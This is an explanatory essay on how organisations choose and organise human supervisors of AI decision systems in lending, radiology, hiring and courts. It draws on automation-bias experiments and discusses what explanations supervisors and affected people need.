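The provider's staff can remove a fault at its source, which nobody at the bank can do, but they have a commercial interest in the model's reputation. The Boeing 737 Max shows how badly supervision can go when it relies on the provider's account. Boeing misled the American aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system. As a result, pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about the system, and even expert pilots could not supervise it properly. Boeing had also considered and rejected a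 warning light for when the system failed to activate.

The bank should therefore get information and repairs from the provider, but appoint somebody else to judge the results. It can't leave automation bias to the provider either, because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the AI Act makes the bank and the provider both responsible for it, though unevenly.

Outside bodies are better at hearing appeals and setting standards than at catching everyday errors. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from varied cultural and professional backgrounds, decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed from Facebook. Such a body can review only a tiny share of decisions, but each ruling can change how the company treats similar cases. For the bank, a panel of customers could similarly consider whether a recent change of job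 should count against applicants at all. The panel would need to know how many more defaults to expect if the bank dropped the rule, but it wouldn't need to understand the model's mathematics.

### Three layers of supervision

An organisation can choose more than one candidate. Gaube and colleagues divide supervision into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer check individual outputs and can stop or change them. People in the systemic layer look for problems across many cases and change the system or the way others use it. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties.

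In the radiology example, a program looks for bleeding in head scans, moves suspicious scans up the worklist, highlights regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist who writes the report supervises in real time by comparing the highlighted region with the image, earlier scans and what is known about the patient. The radiologist can ignore or correct the output, ask for a second opinion or alert the stroke team.

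Senior radiologists, patient-safety staff and system designers make up the systemic layer. They might meet weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update, to study alert rates, corrections and the time the program takes. They can limit the program to certain groups of patients, have it retrained or suspend it. In the compliance layer, hospital compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies compare the program's use with what the authorities approved. They can demand changes or withdraw its certification. They judge the program against formal requirements, so it may fail even if local doctors like it.

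In radiology, other problems besides bias are also noticeable mainly across many cases. A false alert may take only a minute to dismiss, but together false alerts may waste hours of staff time. The program may also become less accurate as the hospital changes its scanners.

Even a careful radiologist can't be expected to notice such changes, because one person sees too few bleeds. Suppose the program used to miss 4% of bleeds and misses 8% after an update. A radiologist who sees 50 bleeds a year would expect two misses a year before the update and four after it. But even without the update, chance would produce four or more misses in about one year in seven, so four misses are only weak evidence that the program has changed. A group of hospitals that sees 1,000 bleeds would expect misses to rise from 40 to 80, which is far too large an increase to put down to chance.

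Combining data can also hide clinically important errors, as Gaube and colleagues warn. If the program starts to miss large bleeds but gets better at finding tiny ones, the overall miss rate may stay the same while patients face more danger. The systemic layer therefore needs someone who can open the scans and judge them. It also needs reports from clinicians who use the program. If a radiologist corrects the same mistake every week without reporting it, those patients are protected, but colleagues elsewhere have to discover the problem for themselves.

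Adding supervisors can also weaken supervision. In the earlier hiring case, each supervisor might leave a problem to the other, which researchers call diffusion of responsibility. In their full description of the case, Gaube and colleagues divide the work among three people. The hiring manager checks whether the score is usable for each applicant, a technician monitors the system's performance across groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is one of fairness.

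Suppose the technician notices that scores have fallen for applicants whose first language isn't English. The technician and the compliance officer may both stop the scoring, and their instructions tell them to use their discretion and report to the other layers. The technician could reasonably report the drop and wait for a ruling on fairness, while the compliance officer assumes that the technician would have stopped anything serious. Meanwhile, the hiring manager would go on using the scores. Gaube and colleagues conclude that such roles need clearer definitions and accountability. Here, the employer could require the technician to stop the scoring whenever the gap between these applicants' scores and other applicants' scores passes an agreed size, and give the compliance officer a deadline for deciding whether it may resume.

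### Can operators supervise their own use of a system?

The AI Act leaves this dispute largely to deployers. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, divides the oversight duty in the Commission's proposal into what must be overseen, when, and by whom. The law answers the last question only in general terms. According to *Judges-in-the-loop?*, institutions that deploy high-risk systems must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires no particular profession or certificate, leaves open whether the operator may also be the supervisor, and requires a second person only for certain biometric identifications.

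The main argument for choosing the operator is that they are already there and know the case. Sometimes nobody else could do the job. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin pumps, which measure glucose and adjust the dose for people with type 1 diabetes. The patient uses the pump, supervises it and is harmed if it goes wrong. They can notice that they are shaking or sweating, check the reading with a finger prick and switch the automation off. A clinician who reviews the data every three months can improve the settings but can't intervene when the pump is about to give too much insulin.

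The patient also has every reason to be careful, whereas a loan officer who accepts a wrong refusal harms somebody else and may save time by doing so. Baum and Laux worry about such conflicts of interest and about the operator's lack of distance from the process. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often introduce AI to overcome the failings of human experts and then appoint the same experts to supervise it. This doesn't rule those experts out, since a person who makes more errors than a model overall can still catch some of the model's errors by using information the model lacks.

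The dispute is especially difficult to settle when the system's users are judges. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers courts that make the judges who use a decision support system responsible for overseeing it under the AI Act. These judges review every output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Letting an official correct a judge's use of the system in a particular case would threaten judicial independence, which is a strong reason to leave individual cases to the judge. That reason doesn't apply to oversight of the system as a whole, because a committee could compare outputs across hundreds of cases and withdraw the system without changing any judgment.

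The same division makes sense outside the courts. Operators can look for the system's errors in their own cases, but they can't easily tell when they rely on it too much, because they would have corrected any error they noticed. Someone else has to check for this. Baum and Laux recommend the independent reviewer mentioned earlier, and also a design that shows operators when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For example, the bank could occasionally show an officer how a colleague judged the same file without seeing the model's score. Baum and Laux don't think either measure fully removes the tension.

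### Choosing supervisors without relying on their virtue

Any supervisor may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democratic theorists have considered the same problem with public officials, and one of their answers is institutionalised distrust. Elections, fixed terms and independent courts are designed on the assumption that people in power may fail, and these protections make it safer for citizens to trust a government. An organisation can choose and check its supervisors on the same assumption.

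A bank would start by justifying each appointment with evidence that the person can do the job and has no strong reason to do it badly. An outside auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and fixed terms reduce that temptation. But an auditor who leaves after a year takes their knowledge of the model with them, so the bank needs both some rotation and a minimum level of experience. It also helps to split up powers, because someone who approved the model and also judges complaints about it has to admit their own mistake before they can correct anyone else's. Affected people should be able to appeal, and publishing the results of supervision would let outsiders see when it has become a formality.

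Institutionalised distrust is also a reason to have groups make decisions, as juries do in court. Twelve people are harder to corrupt than one, and their individual biases may cancel out. How much a group helps depends on its rules. The loan officer in the earlier example corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overturns 10% of right ones. The table gives the average results if the bank appoints several equally good reviewers, who independently judge 1,000 recommendations from a model that gets 50 of them wrong.

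| Who can override the model | Wrong outputs corrected (of 50) | Right outputs spoiled (of 950) | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Either of two reviewers | 42 | 180.5 | 188.5 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 18 | 9.5 | 41.5 |
| A majority of three | 32.4 | 26.6 | 44.2 |

A single reviewer more than doubles the errors, but two who must agree before intervening reduce them. Adding a third reviewer and deciding by majority corrects nearly twice as many wrong recommendations, with a small increase in total errors. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place is much more harmful than a wrong override, the bank might prefer to let either of two reviewers intervene, despite the many extra errors.

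Real groups will do less well than the table suggests. Reviewers who read the same file and see the same score tend to make the same mistakes, and if their judgements always coincided, three reviewers would do no better than one. Discussion can make this worse, because people may follow whoever speaks first. The bank should therefore collect the reviewers' opinions separately before they discuss the case, and choose people with different backgrounds where it can.

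### Cost and delay

A second review is expensive. If a second reviewer spends fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 refusals, the bank pays for 250 hours of work. Reading a random tenth takes 25 hours and gives a fair idea of how often the officers make mistakes, but it does not help the 900 customers whose files nobody rereads. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to save money at the systemic layer, but not when the purpose is dignity, which concerns each customer. The bank could offer a full second review to anyone who asks, although the people who most need one may be the least likely to ask.

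Testing whether the supervisors are effective takes even more resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the difficulty of balancing simple checklists that may not work against empirical tests that take a lot of resources. A small lender can't run a serious experiment for every product it buys. Several lenders that use the same model could share an experiment, but each would still have to check that its own staff have the same time and authority as the people who took part.

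Supervision also takes time. A hospital that held every suspected brain bleed for a second opinion would delay treatment and harm patients, so it may have to act on one radiologist's reading and arrange the second afterwards. Crootof and colleagues reply that slowness is sometimes useful, and suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the risks of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than people can follow. That argument applies only where speed does harm. A mortgage applicant with a deadline for buying a house gains nothing from waiting for an approval, but may gain a lot if somebody reviews a refusal before the bank sends it. The bank could release approvals immediately and hold refusals for review, provided it checks a sample of the approvals for loans that customers can't afford.

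The final table matches each purpose with a suitable supervisor. An organisation with several purposes will often need several people, and for each kind of problem it should name one of them who must act.

| Purpose | Suitable supervisor | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mistakes in individual cases | Operator or second reviewer with time to investigate | The field, the full file and the system's common errors |
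| Allow for unusual circumstances | Someone who deals directly with the affected person | The person's situation and what the system leaves out |
| Find bias and declining accuracy | Technical staff working with a senior specialist | Results by group and over time, and what the errors mean in practice |
| Decide which differences are unfair | Committee, with outside or lay members where possible | The law, the options and who gains or loses from each |
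| Take over in a breakdown | Trained operator on the spot | Signs of failure and how to do the task by hand |
| Justify the decision | The person who made it, or someone with access to its real grounds | Which facts and rules determined the outcome |
| Respect dignity | Reviewer who hears the affected person and can change the result | The person's own account and the grounds for the decision |
| Bear accountability | Manager who approved the system and controls staffing | Known risks, test results, complaints and workloads |
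| Enforce legal duties | Compliance officer or regulator | The rules, the approved use and the records |
| Slow down a dangerous process | Anyone who can withhold approval | When speed causes harm |
| Help people use the system | Front-line staff | What the system needs from people and what its results mean |
| Protect jobs, or show that something has been done | Existing staff | Nothing specific, so better decisions are unlikely to follow |

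## Does expertise make someone a better supervisor?

In experiments, people who are good at a task follow an AI system's wrong advice less often than beginners do, but they still follow a lot of it. This only partly supports the usual preference of organisations for experienced supervisors, which assumes that they will catch more errors. The evidence that general knowledge of AI makes anyone a better supervisor is weak. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were operators checking advice that they used in their own decisions, so the results are a poorer guide to how a second reviewer or a committee would perform.

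### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

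The radiologists coped slightly better with the wrong suggestions. About 28% of them rejected the wrong advice both times, compared with 17% of the other doctors, while 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both cases wrong. Overall, the radiologists correctly diagnosed roughly half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38%. Some of these errors would probably have happened anyway, but no doctor read the X-rays without advice, so we don't know how many.

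Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a doctor who claims to distrust AI will resist its mistakes. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted which doctors would follow the wrong advice. But each doctor saw only two such cases, and someone with an even chance on each would get both wrong a quarter of the time, so the experiment could not reliably tell whether a doctor was susceptible to bad advice or had made both errors by chance.

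*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes levels of experience more finely. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, 27 radiologists graded how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

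| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for a senior reader. If a system is wrong about 50 of 1,000 mammograms and the rates in the table hold, inexperienced readers would grade 10 of those 50 correctly, and very experienced readers would grade 23 correctly. The very experienced readers would catch more than twice as many errors, which is what matters for supervision, but they would still miss more than half.

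These figures probably don't apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the radiologists were reacting to what they believed was a new AI product. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would also soon lose its users' trust.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. When the AI's finding was a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, compared with 63% for the same scans without AI. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47% with AI, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. This is encouraging evidence that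 enough experience can protect a reader completely from the AI's false alarms, but it rests on 30 ratings per group.

A larger experiment was more favourable to less experienced doctors. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans for damage to the anterior cruciate ligament, once with an AI system and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans.

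| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Errors the AI corrected, per person | Errors the AI caused, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 specialists in sports medicine | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 trainees in sports medicine | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| 15 clinicians in general orthopaedics | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

The AI misled the general clinicians nearly three times as often as the specialists, but it also corrected eight times as many of their errors, so they gained the most from it. Taking the AI away from less experienced staff to protect them from automation bias would have made their readings much worse.

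With the AI's help, the 40 clinicians were right on 99% of scans when its diagnosis was right and on 67% when it was wrong. That gap is much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, probably partly because a torn ligament is easier to verify than a mammogram's grade of suspicion. The screen also showed how reliable each AI diagnosis was, which may also have helped. However, two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company and had built the model, so an independent replication would be useful.

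In a newer study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates of breast cancer risk from a language model. Their grading of the images did not get significantly worse, but their recommendations for the patient's care did. In 19% of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the recommendation to match the wrong estimate. A test of image reading alone would have missed most of this harm. The result confirms that wrong advice from newer systems sways trainees, but it doesn't show how senior doctors would respond.

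### Professionals in hiring and lending

Professional experience may help even less when the problem is discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times.

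The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, in the hiring version, or decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back, in the lending version. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

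Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They had favoured women without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. They had also favoured Germans without AI, and the fair AI did not correct that.

The professionals often disagreed with the system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the AI's small influence on each choice was in a consistent direction, which was enough to reverse the overall treatment of women. The disagreements reflected the professionals' own preferences among applicants and did little to correct the AI's.

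Most participants would also have earned more by following either AI every time. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants and did not test it on new ones. But participants with AI support earned no more than those without it, so their overrides improved neither their earnings nor the fairness of the result.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, addresses both points and recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible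 biases.

The experiment had no comparison group of lay people, so it doesn't show whether professionals prevent more discrimination than lay people would. It does show that working in the field is not enough to prevent discrimination. Recruiters might also do better with a full CV and time for an interview than with six facts on a screen. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

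### Knowledge of AI

An employer might instead look for a supervisor who understands AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how such knowledge relates to reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

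Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

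The data support the curve better than they support this interpretation of it. Changing an answer is only a mistake if the original answer was right, and the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because in five practice rounds without time pressure they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The study also included few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

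Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, who receive some teaching about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the comparison group. Cadets also took more notice of how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group's rates were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%).

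A good supervisor should respond to evidence of reliability in this way. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets needed advice much less, since they had correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. The surveys were also three years apart, and people had become more used to AI in between.

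The evidence therefore gives a bank more reason to choose a supervisor for skill at lending than for general knowledge of AI. Neither survey tested the specific knowledge that the Dutch data protection authority asks for, such as which applicants a particular model tends to misjudge. That could well be more useful than knowing how machine learning generally works.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the system

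As AI systems improve, more organisations will have to appoint supervisors who are less accurate than the system they check. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together in such cases. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how people and AI performed separately and together.

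On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and using it as a unit lets researchers pool experiments with different scoring.) But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The average combination therefore fell short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Their 2026 framework classes synergy as the most demanding form of effective supervision.

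A vendor can truthfully claim that its model makes loan officers more accurate, even if officers using the model are less accurate than the model alone. The bank needs the first comparison to decide whether to buy the model, and the second to decide whether officers should be able to override it.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

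The hotel figures suggest that people have difficulty deciding whether to trust the AI or themselves. If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time. The participants therefore had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they could not tell when to use it. People who are better at a task are probably also better at recognising bad advice, which would explain why more skilled people gained from combining their judgement with the AI's and less skilled people did not.

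Most of these experiments involved decisions, and the losses were concentrated there. Results were better when people and AI created something together, such as a text. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the averages describe systems much weaker than today's. If the same pattern still holds, the number of supervisors who reduce accuracy will grow as models improve.

But a supervisor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the outcome. In the knee experiment, the general orthopaedic clinicians working alone were right on 79% of scans and the AI on about 91%, yet together they reached 95.5%. The 40 clinicians combined rejected two thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses and fewer than 1% of its right ones, which easily passes the break-even test described earlier. A supervisor's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether they can recognise the mistakes the system makes.

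This is a reason to limit a weaker supervisor's powers rather than abolish the role. The bank could let a junior loan officer override the model on grounds the officer can verify, such as a forged payslip or a job change at the same pay. If the officer only has an impression that an applicant is more reliable than their score indicates, the file could go to a senior specialist. The officer would then contribute information the model lacks without replacing its prediction with a less accurate judgement.

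Another option is to hide some of the system's outputs so that people decide those cases unaided. The knee researchers estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans, where it misled people more often than it corrected them. Using existing answers rather than a new trial, they calculated that the errors the AI caused would have fallen from 132 to 77, while 806 of its 833 corrections would have remained. A simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that hiding poor outputs helped when the human performed better than the model, but that showing every output was better when the model outperformed the human. Hiding outputs therefore best suits strong supervisors, or a narrow range of cases in which even a weak supervisor does better than the system.

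A weaker supervisor may still suit purposes other than accuracy, such as hearing objections. But an organisation that justifies appointing this person by saying they will catch errors should first test whether they do.

### Overconfidence and training

People may also misjudge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 participants logical reasoning questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little and rejected advice that would have helped them. A confident loan officer might similarly override the model too often and take each override as a sign of good judgement.

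The researchers also tried a tutorial that showed participants that the AI could be wrong. It helped people assess their own performance more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves made better decisions about when to rely on the AI. However, it may have made those decisions worse among people who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because some became too ready to trust their own answers. Before training a supervisor, an organisation should therefore find out whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate themselves.

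Warnings alone don't seem to be enough. Before the knee experiment, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it when its stated confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often in that low-confidence range. The AI accounted for 132 of the 290 errors they made with its help, yet all 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. One said the AI's mistakes were obvious. The clinicians did reject most of those mistakes, which may have made it easy to overlook the ones they had accepted.

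This result casts some doubt on the usual proposals for reducing automation bias. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers in the knee study displayed the AI's reliability and gave basic training, but automation bias persisted. These measures may have reduced it, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of existing reviews, finds that the reviews mostly recommend training and other remedies without pooling evidence on whether those remedies work.

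Supervisors would probably learn more from seeing their own errors. The doctors in the chest X-ray experiment were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, so they had some sense that something was wrong even when they followed bad advice. A hospital could give doctors old cases with known diagnoses and a mix of right and wrong AI outputs, then show them which AI errors they missed and which correct outputs they overrode. It could also teach them to ask a colleague whenever they agree with the system but feel unsure.

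A bank can't check its refusals in this way, but it could build exercises from past loans, including those that officers approved against the model's recommendation. The exercises would still leave out applicants whom both the officer and the model rejected, so officers would get little practice at recognising an unfair refusal.

### Loss of skill through using AI

Even a supervisor who starts out with enough skill may lose some of it by working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres where experienced doctors examined patients' bowels with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

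The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. If loss of skill caused the drop, then in 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed growths they would previously have found.

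The design makes this difficult to establish. In this observational study, the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

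After AI was introduced, doctors who used it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was more than they found without it in the same period, but less than they had found before its introduction. Their skill may have fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or the patients and working conditions may have changed.

Doctors may also stop using a skill without losing it. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less carefully without the marks, but still be able to find growths when paying full attention. In that case, a reminder or a few sessions without AI might restore the old detection rate. If the doctor has become worse at recognising growths, only longer practice would help. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it, both in routine work and after telling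 them to search especially carefully.

Until such trials exist, an organisation that depends on its staff to take over from AI can at least track how well they perform without it. A bank could have each loan officer assess some files every month without seeing the model's score. If it had recorded how well they did before it introduced the model, it could also tell whether they were getting worse.

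## What explanation does the supervisor need, and what is the affected person owed?

Even skilled loan officers can check a refusal only against the information they have. The refused customer usually has even less information and needs it for a different purpose. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) doubts that one explanation could suit everyone who deals with a credit model, including developers, auditors, bank staff and clients.

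In the earlier loan example, the simple formula gave 380 points to a customer who earns 40,000 and has just changed jobs. The bank requires 400. Each full year in the job adds 4 points, each thousand of income adds 2, and a missed payment subtracts 60.

### What each person needs to know

The customer wants to know whether the refusal was based on a mistake and what they can do about it. The bank could write: "We refused your application because your score was 380 and we require 400. We counted no full years in your current job. If you had stayed in your previous job, where you had worked for six years, you would have scored 404. If you think we should count those years, send us proof of them and a loan officer will reconsider." The customer can then check the facts, see which rule to dispute and reply to someone who can change the decision.

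The loan officer needs to know of any reasons to doubt this particular score. The formula shows why the score is low, but not whether a low score is right for this customer. The officer therefore needs to know what the model leaves out, such as the customer's previous jobs and any change in pay. Knowing whether similar applicants repaid their loans would also help, and the bank needs a risk manager who studies many cases to find that out.

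The risk manager needs error rates by group and over time. Suppose the bank tests its refusals by lending to 400 randomly chosen applicants who scored between 360 and 399. As in the earlier example, it earns 2,000 on each repaid loan and loses 10,000 on each default.

| Trial borrowers | Loans | Repaid | Average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed jobs in the past year without losing pay | 200 | 180 (90%) | Gain of 800 |
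| Everyone else | 200 | 140 (70%) | Loss of 1,600 |

The manager has to compare groups to find that the model underrates people who changed jobs. The overall repayment rate in the trial hides this, because it was 80% and the bank needs about 83% to break even, so the threshold looks sensible. No explanation of a single refusal could have revealed the problem either, because each refusal followed the formula exactly. The manager should also compare women and men, and repeat the comparison because the mix of applicants can change. If a large local employer closes, for example, job changers might rise from 50% to 75% of the applicants in this band. Of every 1,000 applicants refused there, 675 would then be job changers who would have repaid, up from 450, even though the model hasn't changed.

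The law limits such trials. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which governs consumer credit in the EU, allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the customer is likely to meet the obligations. The bank would therefore have to stay close to its threshold and would learn little about people with much lower scores.

A regulator needs documentation to check the bank's account of its own decisions. The same article requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they relied on. Suppose the regulator picks 50 refusal letters and reruns each application through the model with the change the letter described. If six are still refused, about one letter in eight was misleading. The regulator can run this check only if the bank kept the data, the letter, the threshold and the version of the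 model it used on the day of the decision. It would also want the officers' overrides and the trial results, to see what the bank knew about job changers and when.

These different needs don't justify hiding useful information from the affected person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, criticises online tests for job candidates in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate. It considers this hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation, because candidates can hardly defend themselves against results they can't see. A bank could reasonably leave the model's technical documentation out of its letter to a customer. But if the officer's screen shows a warning that the model underrates job changers, the bank should also tell a customer who has just changed jobs.

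### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides the gap between the customer's score and a reference score among the inputs. Suppose the typical applicant has spent six years in their job, earns 48,000 and has missed no payments. That applicant scores 420, which is 40 more than the customer. With the simple formula, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two people:

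years in job: 4 × (0 − 6) = −24

income: 2 × (40 − 48) = −16

missed payments: −60 × (0 − 0) = 0

The job change therefore looks like the main reason for the refusal. But suppose the bank compares the customer with the typical *accepted* applicant, who has eight years in the job, earns 60,000 and scores 452. The job now accounts for −32 points and income for −40, so income becomes the main reason for the same refusal. Both calculations are correct, so a bank that is free to choose the reference can partly choose which reason its customers are given. It should therefore fix the reference in advance and state it.

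Opaque models add another difficulty. Suppose the software company replaces the formula with a neural network that gives the same scores, except that it takes off another 20 points if an applicant has both less than a year in the job and an income under 45,000. The customer now scores 360, which is 60 below the typical applicant. To attribute the gap, you can turn the typical applicant into the customer one input at a time, but the result depends on the order. If the job changes first, it costs 24 points and income then costs 36. If income changes first, it costs 16 and the job then costs 44. A widely used method called SHAP averages the contributions over all possible orders:

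years in job: −(24 + 44) / 2 = −34

income: −(36 + 16) / 2 = −26

The two contributions add up to the whole gap of 60 points, but they don't show the officer that 20 of those points come from the combination of a new job and a low income. A pay rise of 5,000 would add 30 points to the score, more than the 26 that SHAP attributes to the entire income gap of 8,000. Real models have many more inputs, and 20 inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates. LIME, another common tool, fits a surrogate of the kind described earlier, so the accuracy of its weights depends on how closely the surrogate matches the model.

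Even a perfect attribution covers only what the model used. It leaves out the six years in the previous job and gives the officer no reason to think that a short time in a job is a fair ground for refusal.

### How counterfactual explanation works

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to an application that would bring it to the threshold. Under the simple formula, the customer is 20 points short and could make up the difference with five full years in the new job, an extra 10,000 of income, or two years in the job and an extra 6,000. For an opaque model, software tries altered applications until the recommendation changes, and usually searches for the smallest change that works. The bank can confirm each answer by running the altered application through the model.

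A decision usually has many correct counterfactuals, and the best one to give depends on what the customer wants to do. Górski distinguishes understanding a decision, contesting it and changing it. If customers want a different result next time, it may help to tell them that cancelling their credit cards would change it, but not that being younger would.

A customer who wants to contest a decision may learn the most from an explanation that names a change they can't make. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was rejected by an automated system. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He couldn't act on either fact, but both gave him grounds to complain of discrimination. Similarly,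 the customer in the loan example can't return to the old job, but knowing that staying there would have produced a score of 404 shows them what to dispute.

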